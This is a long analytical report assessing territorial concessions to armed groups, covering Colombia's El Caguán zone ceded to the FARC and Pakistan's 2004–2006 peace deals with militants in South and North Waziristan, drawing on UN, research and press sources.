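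None of the people the researchers interviewed said that the FARC had taken a child by force. Recruiters promised a better life to poor children, several of them from broken homes, but once they had joined, the children could not leave without a commander's permission. A fifteen-year-old boy went in April 1999 for what he understood to be two months of training and was still there a year later. A thirteen-year-old girl whom the researchers call Carmen said that about fourteen of the roughly 130 members of her unit were under fifteen and at least half were under eighteen. A thirty-year-old commander had pressured her into sex. An official in the ombudsman's office said that 60 percent of FARC fighters were under fifteen, which looks far too high compared with Carmen's account.

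Outside pressure had some effect on the FARC's recruitment of children. Jorge Briceño, a senior commander, admitted in a speech at San Vicente in April 2000 that recruiting children under fifteen had been an error, and residents reported that some children then came home. In February 2001 the FARC handed 62 children to UNICEF and promised to release 500 more. Human rights workers had a fixed place in the zone where they could find and question the commanders, which they did not have elsewhere in Colombia. But in 2001 the UN's office was still receiving complaints that the FARC was recruiting minors in the zone.

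### Training and planning attacks

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights lists complaints that the FARC used the zone "to plan, prepare and direct belligerent actions" and to acquire and store weapons, but doesn't give places, dates or quantities for these as it does for the hostages. Pastrana's photographs came from military intelligence, which was not neutral. The Neiva kidnapping is stronger evidence that the FARC used the zone as a base. Commandos with rifles and explosives forced their way into homes in the city, which was outside the zone, and took their captives back into it.

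The FARC very likely trained fighters in the zone, since it had done so there before the government withdrew. *Control armado y comportamiento electoral* (Higuera-Mendieta, 2017), a study for Colombia's central bank, describes how the group had already built up the south as its rear area during the 1990s, with an officers' school in the Yarí plains and taxes on coca and cattle. The zone removed the risk that the army would attack these facilities, and it let several thousand fighters live openly around their commanders.

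Violence fell inside the zone partly because the FARC moved the fighting elsewhere. Vásquez finds that it fell in San Vicente and in neighbouring Cartagena del Chairá, which lay outside the zone but in practice functioned as part of it. He writes that the FARC shifted the war from there to nearby regions: the Ariari valley to the north and the foothills of central and southern Caquetá.

### Did the zone multiply coca?

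Leonel Castaño, the mayor of Vista Hermosa, estimated that coca rose from 20 percent of local crops before the zone to 80 percent by its end, and he called the town a drug trafficking centre, according to a 2002 wire story, Media Awareness Project's *Colombian Drug Farmers In Flux*. American politicians had predicted a similar outcome. But when reporters asked the US drug policy chief, Barry McCaffrey, about the newly demilitarised area, he said it was "not a major coca-producing region", though he conceded that there was a risk, according to Media Awareness Project's *Colombia Coca Cultivation Has Skyrocketed*.

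The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) began to measure coca from satellite images in 1999. UNODC's *Colombia Coca Survey for 2002* gives hectares for the two departments that contained the zone:

| Survey date | Meta | Caquetá | Both | All Colombia | Share of country surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | 11,384 | 23,718 | 35,102 | 160,119 | 12% |
| August 2000 | 11,123 | 26,603 | 37,726 | 163,289 | 41% |
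| November 2001 | 11,425 | 14,516 | 25,941 | 144,807 | 100% |
| December 2002 | 9,222 | 8,412 | 17,634 | 102,071 | 100% |

Departmental totals show no surge in coca cultivation between March 1999, when the zone was four months old, and November 2001, three months before it closed. Cultivation hardly changed in Meta and fell by 39 percent in Caquetá. Each survey covered more of the country than the last, which if anything should have raised the later figures.

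A smaller increase in coca inside the zone remains possible, because the five municipalities made up only about a quarter of the two departments' area. UNODC attributes much of Caquetá's decline to aerial spraying, which intensified from 2000. If the zone was not sprayed during the talks, coca there could have grown while the department's total fell. Castaño's estimate could then be right for his town, if other parts of Meta cut back by a similar amount. Municipal data cannot show whether this happened because, as Higuera-Mendieta notes, the data on illegal crops do not go back before 2000.

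The US government's satellite survey found the opposite trend. *Coca Cultivation in Colombia, 2001* (2002), a statement by the White House drug policy office (ONDCP), put the national total at 169,800 hectares, up 33,600 in a year. A third of that increase came from an area that clouds had hidden the year before. Because the two surveys disagree on whether national cultivation rose or fell, they are a poor basis for precise claims about the zone's five municipalities.

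The FARC may have earned more from coca even if farmers planted no more of it. Vásquez says the group went from taxing growers to taxing buyers of coca paste, at about 15 percent per kilo in 2000, and then moved towards controlling the whole chain. His evidence comes mainly from Cartagena del Chairá, outside the zone, but the executions in Vista Hermosa for breaking the coca monopoly suggest the same policy inside it. But he also records that the FARC proposed a five-year, foreign-funded pilot scheme to replace coca in Cartagena del Chairá if the army left that municipality too. The government answered that a pilot could just as well take place in the existing zone.

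### Households on either side of the border

Pérez-Cardona asked whether people who had lived under the FARC in the zone were better or worse off twelve years later than their neighbours. He compared farms just inside the border with farms just outside it, because the zone was poor and remote long before 1998 and comparing it with the rest of rural Colombia would prove little. He argues that which side a remote farm fell on was close to accidental, since the government had drawn the zone along existing municipal boundaries.

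The data come from Colombia's 2014 agricultural census, which recorded the location of each farm. His sample has about 43,000 households within 100 kilometres of the border, and most of the estimates use only those within 6 to 26 kilometres. He left out the border of La Uribe because it runs along a mountain range, where the two sides differ too much. In simplified form, the equation is

y = α + τZ + γd + θ(d × Z) + controls + error,

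where y is an outcome such as years of schooling, Z is 1 for a farm inside the zone and 0 for one outside, and d is the distance to the border. The terms in d allow the outcome to change gradually with distance on each side. The coefficient τ is the sudden jump at the line itself, which he reads as the effect of the zone.

The jumps mostly favour the zone:

- People inside had about 0.4 more years of schooling, or 0.1 standard deviations.
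- Piped water was more common by 11 percentage points, which at least doubled the sample average, and sewerage by 2 points.
- Revenue per hectare, his measure of yield, was 16 percent higher, and total farm revenue at least 35 percent higher.
- Literacy, health insurance, electricity and the quality of walls and floors showed no clear difference.

He attributes the gains to the FARC's building works and to lower violence. Households inside the zone were 10 percentage points less likely to report forced displacement, nearly 60 percent below the average, and they reported fewer land seizures. The schooling gain appears only among people who were of school age while the zone existed, which fits this explanation well. Extra public money after 2002 does not seem to explain the results, because the former zone's municipalities received no more than similar ones elsewhere. Farmers inside the zone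 had also shifted towards perennial crops, which take years to pay off and so make sense only for people who expect to stay.

Some of the results are fragile. When Pérez-Cardona moved the border to four false positions, where no jump should appear, he still found significant jumps in total revenue at two of them. For schooling, he found no effect at three of the four, but the estimate is sensitive to the width of the strip of land he includes. Many of the results also lose statistical significance if the best-off 10 percent of people inside the zone are removed to account for the possibility that they moved in later.

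There are two further problems with the groups being compared. If the FARC moved its war to the surrounding districts, as Vásquez describes, then the farms just outside the line are a poor guide to life without a zone, because they may have done worse as a result of being next to it. The UN's office reported that in 2001 paramilitaries were also setting up roadblocks around the zone, extorting money and executing people who came out of it. Part of the measured benefit may therefore reflect harm to the neighbours. The second problem is that the 2014 census could count only people who were still there, so it leaves out the dead and probably most of the families who fled in 1999.

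The study is compatible with the reports of killings. The FARC abducted and shot people it suspected, but a few dozen such deaths would barely change an average across tens of thousands of residents, most of whom had less fighting around them than before. Pérez-Cardona declines to conclude that rebel rule promotes development. He compares it with a countryside at war and a largely absent state, and an armed group without local rivals can look good by that standard.

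### Elections in the zone

Higuera-Mendieta compared local elections in the five municipalities with those in the rest of Colombia, before and after the FARC consolidated its control. He estimates that the winning mayoral candidate's vote share was 26.7 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. He interprets this as local power becoming concentrated under an armed group that tolerated few competitors.

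The headline estimate combines the elections of 1997 and 2000, but the entire increase in the winner's share comes from 1997, a year before the zone existed, when the effect was 39 points. In 2000, the only local election held while the FARC had the zone to itself, the winner's share was 12 points lower than expected. The chance that the mayor's party would lose office rose by about 30 points that year, although this estimate only narrowly passes a lenient statistical test. With five municipalities and one election, a couple of unusual local contests could produce either of the 2000 figures.

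Higuera-Mendieta attributes the result of the 2000 vote to the FARC's hostility toward the dominant Liberals of Caquetá, which opened the way for their rivals. Diego Turbay, a leading Liberal, was murdered two months after the vote, so his death cannot have influenced it, but the campaign against his faction had begun years earlier. Vásquez records that the FARC assassinated the governor of Caquetá, a member of that faction, in June 1996. The FARC seems to have been altering local politics well before Pastrana gave it the zone, and the 2000 vote suggests that it was better at bringing down the established party than at installing one of its own.

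### Who gained strength during the pause

Press estimates in 2002 put the FARC at about 18,000 fighters, roughly 10 percent more than in 1998. Official Colombian counts ran to more than 20,000. These numbers are too unreliable to show how much of the growth came from the zone, and the group recruited all over the country. But the FARC was larger and probably richer when the talks ended than when they began.

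The FARC's enemies had grown faster than the FARC. The paramilitaries roughly tripled in number over the same years, by Tokatlian's figures, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights found them spreading into regions where they had never had much presence. The army more than doubled its number of professional, non-conscript soldiers between 1998 and 2002. American money under Plan Colombia paid for dozens of helicopters and trained new counter-narcotics battalions. Vásquez calls the result the most important overhaul of the armed forces to meet the guerrilla threat. Two of the main bases for this overhaul, Larandia and Tres Esquinas, were in Caquetá, a short flight from the zone.

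The change was visible in battle. In 1998, before the zone was created, the FARC destroyed an elite army battalion at El Billar, in Caquetá, killing 83 men and capturing 43. Vásquez regards this as the height of the FARC's military power in the region. In late 2000, Human Rights Watch reports, the army intercepted a FARC column in the north-east of the country, and the guerrillas it killed or captured included dozens of children. Higuera-Mendieta, drawing on the Colombian scholar Eduardo Pizarro, adds that the state's air superiority prevented the FARC from carrying out its plan to encircle Bogotá.

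After 2002 the government sent a task force of about 15,000 into the southern jungles in an offensive called Plan Patriota. By 2007, according to Vásquez, the FARC's 14th Front, the unit with the longest history on the lower Caguán river, had lost almost half its fighters, and the FARC was merging units to keep them going. But the FARC had not lost the region, and in 2008 it was still kidnapping, extorting money and recruiting minors there.

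The state therefore made better use of these three years than the FARC did, the opposite of what the zone's opponents had predicted. The zone only partly explains this. Washington's main motive was cocaine, and it would probably have sent much of the aid without the talks. The pause may have given the army time to train and equip without having to defend the remote southern garrisons that the FARC had been overrunning. The FARC had the use of its territory during this time, but it acquired nothing that could stop a helicopter fleet.

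### When the army came back

The government sent in nearly 4,000 troops in February 2002. They took the towns, while the FARC stayed in the countryside, where it kept a presence until 2016. Residents came under suspicion for having obeyed the FARC, which had been the only authority available to them. Pérez-Cardona describes officials who stigmatised whole communities as guerrilla supporters, and soldiers who could not tell villagers from undercover FARC militia. To cut off the group's supplies, the army and police restricted the movement of food, fuel and toiletries from the towns to the villages.

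The worst came in the neighboring municipality, Cartagena del Chairá, where the offensive began in earnest in 2004. On 11 February that year, helicopters landed 120 men at Peñas Coloradas, a river settlement that had become the FARC's main coca market. They arrested fourteen people, and most of the inhabitants fled. Planes sprayed food crops along with the coca, and controls on food shipments made the lost crops harder to replace. Vásquez finds that 77 percent of the municipality's conflict-related violence between 1988 and mid-2010 occurred after the talks ended. Over the whole period, state forces committed 80 percent of the violent acts against civilians there. In San Vicente, they committed 63 percent and the FARC 36 percent. Vásquez argues that each side used more violence where it was trying to break the other's hold on the population, and less where its own hold was secure.

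Colombia's highest administrative court refused in 2001 to annul the zone, but later ruled several times that the state had violated the residents' rights. It found that by withdrawing, the government had failed to protect them from the FARC.

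## South Waziristan, Pakistan: the Shakai and Sararogha deals of 2004–2005

Pakistan had far less to withdraw from South Waziristan than Colombia had from El Caguán, which had a more or less ordinary local state before the soldiers and police left. Pakistan had chosen not to station its army in South Waziristan after independence in 1947. The army entered after 2001 and lost men, and by early 2005 it had made two deals with local commanders. Neither deal opened peace talks. The government wanted the commanders to stop attacking soldiers and sheltering foreign fighters, and in return it let them keep their weapons and stay at home.

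### How Pakistan governed the tribal areas

South Waziristan was the largest of the seven agencies, or districts, of the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), a strip along the Afghan border that had about 3.2 million people in 1998. South Waziristan's two main tribes were the Wazirs, whose Ahmadzai branch lived around the town of Wana, and the Mehsuds.

International Crisis Group's *Pakistan's Tribal Areas* (2006) describes how Pakistan ran FATA through a system inherited from British India. In each agency a federal official, the political agent, was administrator, tax collector and judge. He paid the maliks, tribal elders whom the state recognised as intermediaries, and could take away their status. He kept order with levies and *khassadars*, militias of local tribesmen. He could send a case to a jirga, an assembly of elders, but he chose its members and could ignore its verdict.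 Residents could not appeal to Pakistan's ordinary courts.

The Frontier Crimes Regulations of 1901 made a whole tribe responsible for crimes on its land. If the tribe failed to produce a wanted man, the political agent could fine it, arrest any of its members, seize their property and cut them off from the rest of the country. The government relied on this principle in both deals, expecting the elders to control the militants.

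The elders were already losing their authority. The war against the Soviet army in Afghanistan in the 1980s had brought money and weapons to clerics and commanders. The introduction of universal suffrage in 1996 ended the maliks' monopoly on electing FATA's members of parliament. The state banned political parties from the area but let one religious party, the Jamiat Ulema-e-Islam (JUI-F), operate freely. The JUI-F was close to the Taliban, and its politicians brokered both deals.

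### Why the army went in

Pakistani officials estimated that 500 to 600 foreign fighters crossed into the tribal areas after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Most were Arabs, Uzbeks and Chechens. Some joined veterans of the 1980s who had married into local families, and many paid well for shelter. Under pressure from Washington, Pakistan eventually deployed about 80,000 soldiers and paramilitaries in FATA.

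In March 2004 the army attacked a 50-square-kilometre area around Kalusha, near Wana, while the political agent's staff were still negotiating with the tribe. Five militants controlled the area, among them Nek Muhammad, a 27-year-old who had commanded Taliban fighters in Afghanistan. His men and their foreign guests ambushed the troops, and 46 soldiers and paramilitaries died in the operation. Artillery and helicopter fire killed civilians, which turned many undecided residents against the army.

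### The Shakai deal

The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the army and five militants made peace on 24 April 2004 at a religious school in Shakai, a village near Wana. Lieutenant-General Safdar Hussain, the army's commander in Peshawar, pardoned the five men in return for a pledge to live peacefully and not to use Pakistani soil against any other country. He announced 91 million rupees for development and the release of 50 of the 163 people the army had captured in March, and said more would be freed later. Foreign militants could stay if they registered by 30 April and their hosts vouched for them.

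The army did not promise to withdraw, and its spokesman said troop numbers would not fall. Shakai was therefore an enclave only in a loose sense, because soldiers stayed in the district but agreed to leave five armed commanders alone. The militants kept their weapons, apart from a few given as symbolic gifts. In his May 2004 report *All Quiet on the North-Western Front*, Yusufzai calls the deal an "unwritten agreement" and says the government also agreed to compensate tribesmen for demolished homes.

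PA-X, the University of Edinburgh's archive of peace agreements, holds a document titled *Shakai Peace Agreement*, dated 5 July 2004, more than two weeks after Nek Muhammad's death. Elders from around Shakai signed it, promising to shelter no local or foreign terrorists, to hand over any they found along with the host, and to supply armed volunteers on request. The text contains no amnesty or release of prisoners, so it is evidently a later agreement with the tribes. The 40 million rupees it mentions were more likely a bond that the elders could lose than the grant described in the archive's summary, because the text lets the government confiscate "the collateral" after a violation.

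The April deal broke down over its terms on foreigners. In Dawn's *Tribesmen resist registration* (2004), Nek Muhammad insisted that he had never agreed to register anyone and that there were no foreign militants to register. A member of parliament who had guaranteed the deal backed him on registration. Officials replied that Nek Muhammad himself had told them that 27 foreigners had died protecting him in March.

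Mahmood Shah, the retired brigadier in charge of security for FATA, asked why Nek Muhammad had not objected when the general announced the registration deadline, and why he had later asked for more time. But the government's own clarification, in Dawn's *New tribal lashkar formed* (2004), did not include registration among the deal's three main points: the militants would renounce militancy, nobody would use Pakistani soil for terrorism, and foreigners had a right to live honourably. Both sides probably left registration vague at Shakai because each needed the ceremony to go ahead.

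On 11 May a tribal militia of 1,800 men, raised to hunt the foreigners, refused to start until it saw the text of the agreement. According to Dawn's *Lashkar drops militants' hunt* (2004), the deputy administrator in Wana told the elders to ask Nek Muhammad for the document. Nek Muhammad said he had a copy but would not show it because the government was sensitive about making it public.

A compromise may still have been possible. According to a mediator cited in Dawn's *Nek Mohammad parts ways with foreign militants, claims official* (2004), Nek Muhammad said that 30 to 35 foreigners had been ready to register but fled when the government insisted that they appear in person at a paramilitary camp. The story is second-hand and contradicts his claim that there were no foreign militants, but the foreigners' fear of going to the camp is plausible, because they had only a general's word that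 they would be allowed to leave.

At the end of May the government turned to collective punishment, closing about 6,000 shops in Wana and arresting tribesmen, including thirteen elders. In June it lifted the amnesty and sent jets to bomb suspected hideouts around Shakai. On 17 June a missile killed Nek Muhammad at a house, along with two of the owner's sons, aged about fifteen and nine. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, lists the attack as the first known American drone strike in Pakistan. Pakistan's army claimed the attack as its own, but the New York Times later reported that the CIA had agreed to kill Nek Muhammad in exchange for access to Pakistani airspace.

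On 10 May, more than five weeks before the strike, officials were privately admitting that the deal was dead. The dates therefore do not support the claim in Newsline (2006), a Pakistani magazine, that the strike wrecked the peace process.

### The Sararogha agreement

By then the militants were also organising among the Mehsuds. Two commanders there, Baitullah Mehsud and Abdullah Mehsud, who were not related, took in fleeing fighters and set up training camps and bomb workshops. The army offered both an amnesty but withdrew Abdullah's after his men kidnapped two Chinese engineers in October 2004.

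Baitullah accepted. PA-X's *Agreement Between the Tribe Mehsud and the Government of Pakistan* (2005) fits on one page, dated 7 February 2005. It has six clauses:

- Baitullah and his allies will not shelter or help foreign militants.
- They will not fire on officials, attack government installations or obstruct development projects.
- The government drops all proceedings against them for past acts, and the tribe must hand over any who offend again.
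- The tribe must hand over other suspects found on its land.
- The tribe and the political administration will settle any further issues by consultation.
- If anyone breaks the agreement, the local authorities may act under existing law.

The fourth clause was aimed at Abdullah. Baitullah and a committee of 21 tribesmen who had negotiated the deal signed it. The archived text has no government signature, although an assistant political agent represented the state at the ceremony, according to Dawn's *Amnesty granted to militant leader* (2005). Mahmood Shah called the event an "unconditional surrender". Baitullah, whose supporters were chanting "Down with America", denied that he had surrendered.

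In the written deal, the state gave up only the right to prosecute Baitullah and about a hundred followers. The militants later claimed that it had also promised orally to stop moving troops through Mehsud territory. The Jamestown Foundation's *Recent Developments in Waziristan* reports that at the ceremony Baitullah was still demanding the removal of checkpoints, which suggests that he did not yet have that promise. The army seems to have pulled back somewhere, though, because *The Taliban's Turf War in South Waziristan* (Niazi, 2007) mentions bunkers that troops had left behind after a deal in 2005.

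The agreement did not require Baitullah's men to disarm or to hand over the foreigners already with them. It did not mention attacks in Afghanistan, and a Pakistani newspaper reported that senior Taliban leaders had urged him to sign so that the movement could concentrate on the war there. It also did not protect residents or forbid the militants to tax and judge them, which the 2006 accord in North Waziristan later tried to do.

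The Mehsud elders were to check compliance, with no outside body involved. In Colombia the government had at least promised international verification. According to Mahmood Shah, the elders had pledged personal sureties "involving an unlimited amount". But they had no force that could arrest Baitullah, and an elder who reported him would look like a government informer to the militants.

### Elders, courts and captured soldiers

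Gunmen shot dead two journalists returning from the ceremony, about 100 metres from the army's headquarters in Wana. Attacks on the security forces resumed in July 2005, according to The National's *Taliban talks are an uncertain solution to Pakistan's crisis*, so any restraint the deal brought lasted about five months. Estimates of army deaths vary widely. A column in The Express Tribune puts them at 230 in South Waziristan in 2005 alone. An article in Outlook India cites a database of news reports that counted only 176 dead soldiers between January 2005 and August 2006, and says the real figure could be much higher.

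The militants also killed elders. In CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US Military Academy, the journalist Daud Khattak reports that soon after the Shakai deal, Nek Muhammad's faction began assassinating the elders who had helped negotiate it. The Express Tribune column accuses Baitullah of doing the same under the Sararogha agreement and replacing the elders with his own men. Neither gives a death toll. The figure of more than 150 murdered maliks and clerics comes from International Crisis Group and refers to North Waziristan.

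By 2006 the civil administration in South Waziristan had to negotiate with militant commanders over how to run the area. Officials admitted that the commanders ruled it by night. In both North and South Waziristan, militants set up committees to raise funds, taxed businesses and held summary trials. They attacked music shops and closed barbershops, and a Taliban council told one district official to grow a beard "if he was a real Muslim". In early 2007 Yusufzai considered the Pakistani Taliban the "de facto political leadership" of both agencies, according to MERIP's *The Pakistan Taliban* (2007).

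There is also evidence that militants rearmed. The Taliban reportedly opened recruiting offices in Wana and in the Mehsud town of Makeen. *Deal or no deal?*, from the Islamabad research centre CRSS, finds that until September 2007 militants ran training camps around Makeen and Ladha with little interruption and kept helping foreign fighters reach Afghanistan.

On 30 August 2007 Baitullah's men captured more than 150 soldiers by the government's count, or 300 by their own. His spokesman told Dawn that he would not discuss their release until the government honoured the Sararogha agreement, meaning its supposed promise to restrict troop movements. Two and a half years after the signing, the two sides were again disputing this unwritten term. The spokesman also claimed responsibility for kidnapping ten paramilitaries in Mohmand, another tribal agency, so Baitullah's reach now extended well beyond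 his own tribe's land.

That December several militant groups formed an alliance, Tehrik-i-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), led by Baitullah. By 2009 the United States was offering five million dollars for him and the army was preparing to attack his headquarters (Syed 2010, *Pakistan's New Offensive in South Waziristan*). An American drone killed him in August 2009. The TTP survived him, and Pakistan was still making truces with it in 2021.

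### What the deals added

Much of this began before either deal. Foreign fighters had been arriving since late 2001. The five commanders already controlled the land around Kalusha when the army attacked it, and Baitullah had his camps before he signed.

North Waziristan offers a rough comparison, because the government had no accord with the militants there until September 2006. In December 2005 militants executed some two dozen alleged criminals in the centre of the main town, Miramshah, and by April 2006 they had killed the 150 elders and clerics. The killing of elders and the Taliban courts therefore did not depend on a deal. But the comparison is limited because many of the militants in the north had moved there to escape the army's operations in the south.

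The deals' clearest effect was to raise the commanders' standing. Khattak describes Nek Muhammad as relatively obscure until senior officers negotiated with him. The state had always worked through maliks in the district, so when a general publicly embraced a young commander, tribesmen could see whom the army now took seriously. The Sararogha agreement also raised Baitullah's standing, and it gave the elders a duty they could not perform.

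Money probably mattered too. In the most specific account, from International Crisis Group, the government admitted in November 2004 that it had paid 540,000 dollars to Nek Muhammad's old associates around Wana, who had by then accepted an amnesty. The money was ostensibly to settle their debts to al-Qaeda. Khattak links a similar payment to the Shakai deal, while the Express Tribune column links one to Baitullah's. Khattak, who had seen some of the war damage himself, also writes that compensation to militants far exceeded the damage and in effect paid for later operations.

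It is much less certain that the army would have done better by fighting on. Its offensive in March 2004 had failed, and the bombing that June drove fighters elsewhere without destroying their movement. FFI (2006), a study from Norway's defence research institute, argues that the state's responses may have created a vicious circle. The deals most likely sped up the rise of men who would have been dangerous anyway, and they used up the elders' remaining authority.

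### The expulsion of the Uzbeks in 2007

The first deal had collapsed in the Wazir country around Wana. In spring 2007 Taliban fighters there, unlike those in the Mehsud areas, drove out the foreigners whom Nek Muhammad had refused to register.

The largest foreign contingent belonged to the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan. Maulvi Omar, who hosted it near Wana, was a relative of Nek Muhammad and wanted to avenge him by fighting Pakistan. The Afghan Taliban wanted their allies to fight American troops in Afghanistan instead. Niazi reports that when the Uzbeks refused, the Taliban deposed Omar, who was backing the Uzbeks, and replaced him with Mullah Nazir, an Ahmadzai Wazir from a weaker sub-clan. Local people also objected to the Uzbeks, who had taken over Wazir land and ignored tribal custom. Fighting broke out in March after tribesmen found the body of an Arab fighter and suspected the Uzbeks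 of murdering him, according to Pakistani officials quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Uzbek Fighters in Pakistan Reportedly Return to Afghanistan*.

Within about three weeks more than 200 Uzbeks were dead, including some who had been holding the bunkers that the army abandoned after the 2005 deal. Dawn's *Azam Warsak cleared of Uzbeks* (2007) reports that on 9 April around 2,000 tribal volunteers and fighters allied with Nazir entered Azam Warsak, the last problem area, and raised white flags. On 15 April the Ahmadzai Wazirs and Nazir's commanders agreed in writing to stop helping Uzbek fighters. PA-X's *Ahmadzai Wazir Wana Peace Agreement* has more than fifty signatories.

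Pakistani officials presented the expulsion of the Uzbeks as the belated fulfilment of the Shakai deal and claimed to have supported Nazir with weapons, money and artillery. Their help may have shortened the fighting, but the motives were local, apart from the Afghan Taliban's wish to keep Pakistan out of their war. The government's tolerance left Nazir free to act on those motives, just as it had left Maulvi Omar free to shelter the Uzbeks for the previous two years.

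The state still gained a good deal, because it was rid of a hostile foreign force around Wana that three years of army operations had failed to remove. Nazir also kept out of Baitullah's war on Pakistan and, according to Jamestown Foundation's *A Post-Mortem Analysis of Mullah Nazir*, stuck to the agreements he made with the government in 2007 and 2009. Unlike Baitullah, he had his own reason to keep them, since his enemies were the Uzbeks and their Mehsud allies and he was focused on the war in Afghanistan.

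The government did not recover control of Wana. Nazir went on supporting Arab fighters and the war in Afghanistan. His 2008 alliance with a North Waziristan commander opposed the Uzbeks' return but placed no restrictions on al-Qaeda's Arab members or on attacks in Afghanistan (Long War Journal, 2008). The murder of elders also continued. In 2008 Nazir's rival Noorul Islam, one of the five men pardoned at Shakai, reportedly claimed several killings of Ahmadzai leaders as revenge for Nazir's alliance with the government, according to Jamestown Foundation's *South Waziri Tribesmen Organize Counterinsurgency Lashkar* (2008).

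In 2012, a suicide bomber wounded Nazir, who then ordered Mehsud civilians as well as fighters to leave Ahmadzai Wazir land. An American drone strike killed him a few weeks later.

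## North Waziristan, Pakistan: the 2006 accord and its renewal

While Pakistan was making its two deals in South Waziristan, the war spread to neighbouring North Waziristan. By early 2006 militants controlled the area around its main towns, Miramshah and Mir Ali, and civil officials seldom left their buildings. In March the army attacked a suspected hideout near the border and claimed to have killed 45 people. Two days later fighters attacked a paramilitary convoy near Mir Ali, and the battle spread to Miramshah. International Crisis Group argues that Pakistan's military ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, worried more about the army's losses and morale than about foreign complaints, because the army was his only constituency.

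In May Musharraf appointed Ali Mohammad Jan Orakzai, a retired general from the tribal areas, as governor of the North-West Frontier Province, which made him responsible for FATA. The leader of the JUI-F, which had brokered the southern deals, arranged a month-long ceasefire from 25 June. The government freed about 50 prisoners, but the militants wanted all the prisoners released. They extended the ceasefire on 25 August, after the government agreed to release the rest and dismantle its new checkpoints.

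The government thus made most of its concessions before anyone signed, which left it little to withhold if the militants broke their word. According to an analysis Dawn published at the time of the signing, the state had freed the captured militants, returned their weapons, restored the tribes' privileges, abandoned 12 checkpoints and moved the troops into forts.

### The terms

The accord of 5 September 2006 filled three pages, with 16 clauses and four sub-clauses, according to Dawn's *Waziristan accord signed* (2006). The militants and the tribe made six main promises:

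- Nobody would cross into Afghanistan to fight, though people could still cross to trade or visit relatives.
- Nobody would attack the security forces or government property, or carry out targeted killings.
- Nobody would set up a parallel administration. The political agent would settle disputes together with the tribe.
- Militants would stay out of the neighbouring districts beyond FATA.
- Foreigners would leave Pakistan, or live peacefully and obey the law if they could not leave.
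- The militants would return captured vehicles, weapons and radios.

The government in turn promised to:

- end its ground and air operations;
- release everyone it had arrested in them, and not arrest them again for past acts;
- remove the new checkpoints and put tribal levies back on the old ones;
- return seized weapons and vehicles, and pay compensation for deaths and damage;
- let tribesmen carry arms openly, except heavy weapons.

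The English text of the *Peace Agreement in North Waziristan (Miranshah Peace Accord)* in the PA-X Peace Agreements Database omits the promise to end operations. This text is probably incomplete, because the promise was the militants' main gain and appears in both Dawn's report and the translation that International Crisis Group obtained.

The clause on foreigners conceded more than the Shakai deal, which had collapsed over their registration. The new accord dropped registration and let foreigners stay if "some compulsion" prevented them from leaving. As Dawn's analysis pointed out, most would face prosecution at home, so almost any of them could claim compulsion. Barely an hour after the ceremony, a spokesman for the militants said there were no foreign militants in North Waziristan. Dawn reported that in December Orakzai acknowledged to reporters that 150 to 200 remained, although he said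 the number had fallen since 2004.

The border clause was also weak. It banned crossing the frontier to fight but did not mention recruiting, training or storing weapons for the war in Afghanistan. The levies who took over the checkpoints had to tell fighters from traders even though both could lawfully carry rifles.

### Who signed, and who could enforce it

The government maintained that it had made peace with tribal elders. The archived text supports this, naming the political agent and the elders of the Utmanzai tribe as the two parties. But International Crisis Group's translation adds "local mujahidin, Taliban" and clerics to the second party, and Dawn reports that seven militants signed for the Taliban's council. The two most important commanders, Hafiz Gul Bahadur and Sadiq Noor, sent representatives to sign for them instead of attending. The political agent signed for the government,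 and the major-general who oversaw the ceremony embraced the militants afterwards. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, later versions carried close to 50 names.

This vagueness suited everyone involved. Pakistan could tell its allies that it had not made a deal with the Taliban, and the commanders could leave the elders to answer for any breach. Latif Afridi, a former member of parliament from FATA, said he had seen a letter in which Mullah Omar, the leader of the Afghan Taliban, endorsed the accord. A government spokesman called the story baseless.

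A committee of ten clerics, elders and officials was to monitor compliance. If a person or group broke the accord, "action shall be taken", but the text did not specify what action, who would take it, or how soon. The elders on the committee had good reason to fear the militants, since so many elders in the agency had been murdered. The officials worked for a government that wanted the accord to look like a success. The committee's first case concerned ten men arrested in North Waziristan after a Taliban attack in the neighbouring Afghan province of Khost. According to International Crisis Group, the committee freed most of them for lack of evidence. Outlook India reports that Mahmood Shah, FATA's former security chief, called the accord weaker than its predecessors and said the Taliban's pledges were no more than a general statement.

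General Ehsan ul-Haq, who had just retired as chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, expressed a similar view in November 2007, when he told an American newspaper that al-Qaeda and the Taliban had used the accord to regroup and to carry out attacks in both countries. He said the government should have monitored the accord better and reacted to even the smallest violations from the start. The government eventually saw that the strategy had to change, he said, but it kept quiet and waited for the other side to break the agreement because it did not want the blame for doing so itself. Dawn described him as the first senior Pakistani official, though a retired one, to admit that the truce had gone wrong.

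Like Pastrana in Colombia, the government could penalize the militants only by ending the whole arrangement. For the next ten months, Pakistan and its allies disputed whether foreigners were living in the agency and whether fighters were crossing the border. An independent monitor with access to the agency could have settled both questions, though it could not have forced the militants to comply.

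### Violence inside Pakistan

Outlook India cites a database that recorded 846 deaths in the conflict, 181 of them civilian, in the 20 months before the accord, or about 42 deaths a month. The paper's contributor thought the deal a capitulation but agreed that the shooting had stopped in July. Violence therefore fell with the ceasefire, two months before the signing.

According to an unsigned assessment from the Pakistani side at the end of the archived text of the accord, attacks on officials and the security forces had "completely ceased", nobody had murdered an elder or a journalist in the agency since the signing, and displaced people had returned home. These claims are too absolute to accept in full, but the army did gain a respite. International Crisis Group, citing the magazine Newsline, reports that the army had lost about 600 soldiers and paramilitaries in the two Waziristans since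 2004.

The restraint did not extend to residents. Within days of the signing, militants beheaded two people they accused of spying for the United States. Dawn's analysis describes vigilantes who patrolled Miramshah in groups of five or six and seized and punished people. The Taliban opened two offices in the agency, ostensibly to implement the accord, and by October a Pakistani newspaper reported that people were taking their disputes there instead of to the political agent. The promise not to set up a parallel administration was broken almost at once, apparently with the government's consent.

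### Attacks in Afghanistan

Six weeks after the signing, Pakistan's prime minister, Shaukat Aziz, claimed that infiltration from North Waziristan had been "reduced dramatically". The remarks reported by RFE/RL include no figures. When American officers said attacks had risen, Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that insurgents based in Afghanistan were responsible, according to the Washington Times (2006).

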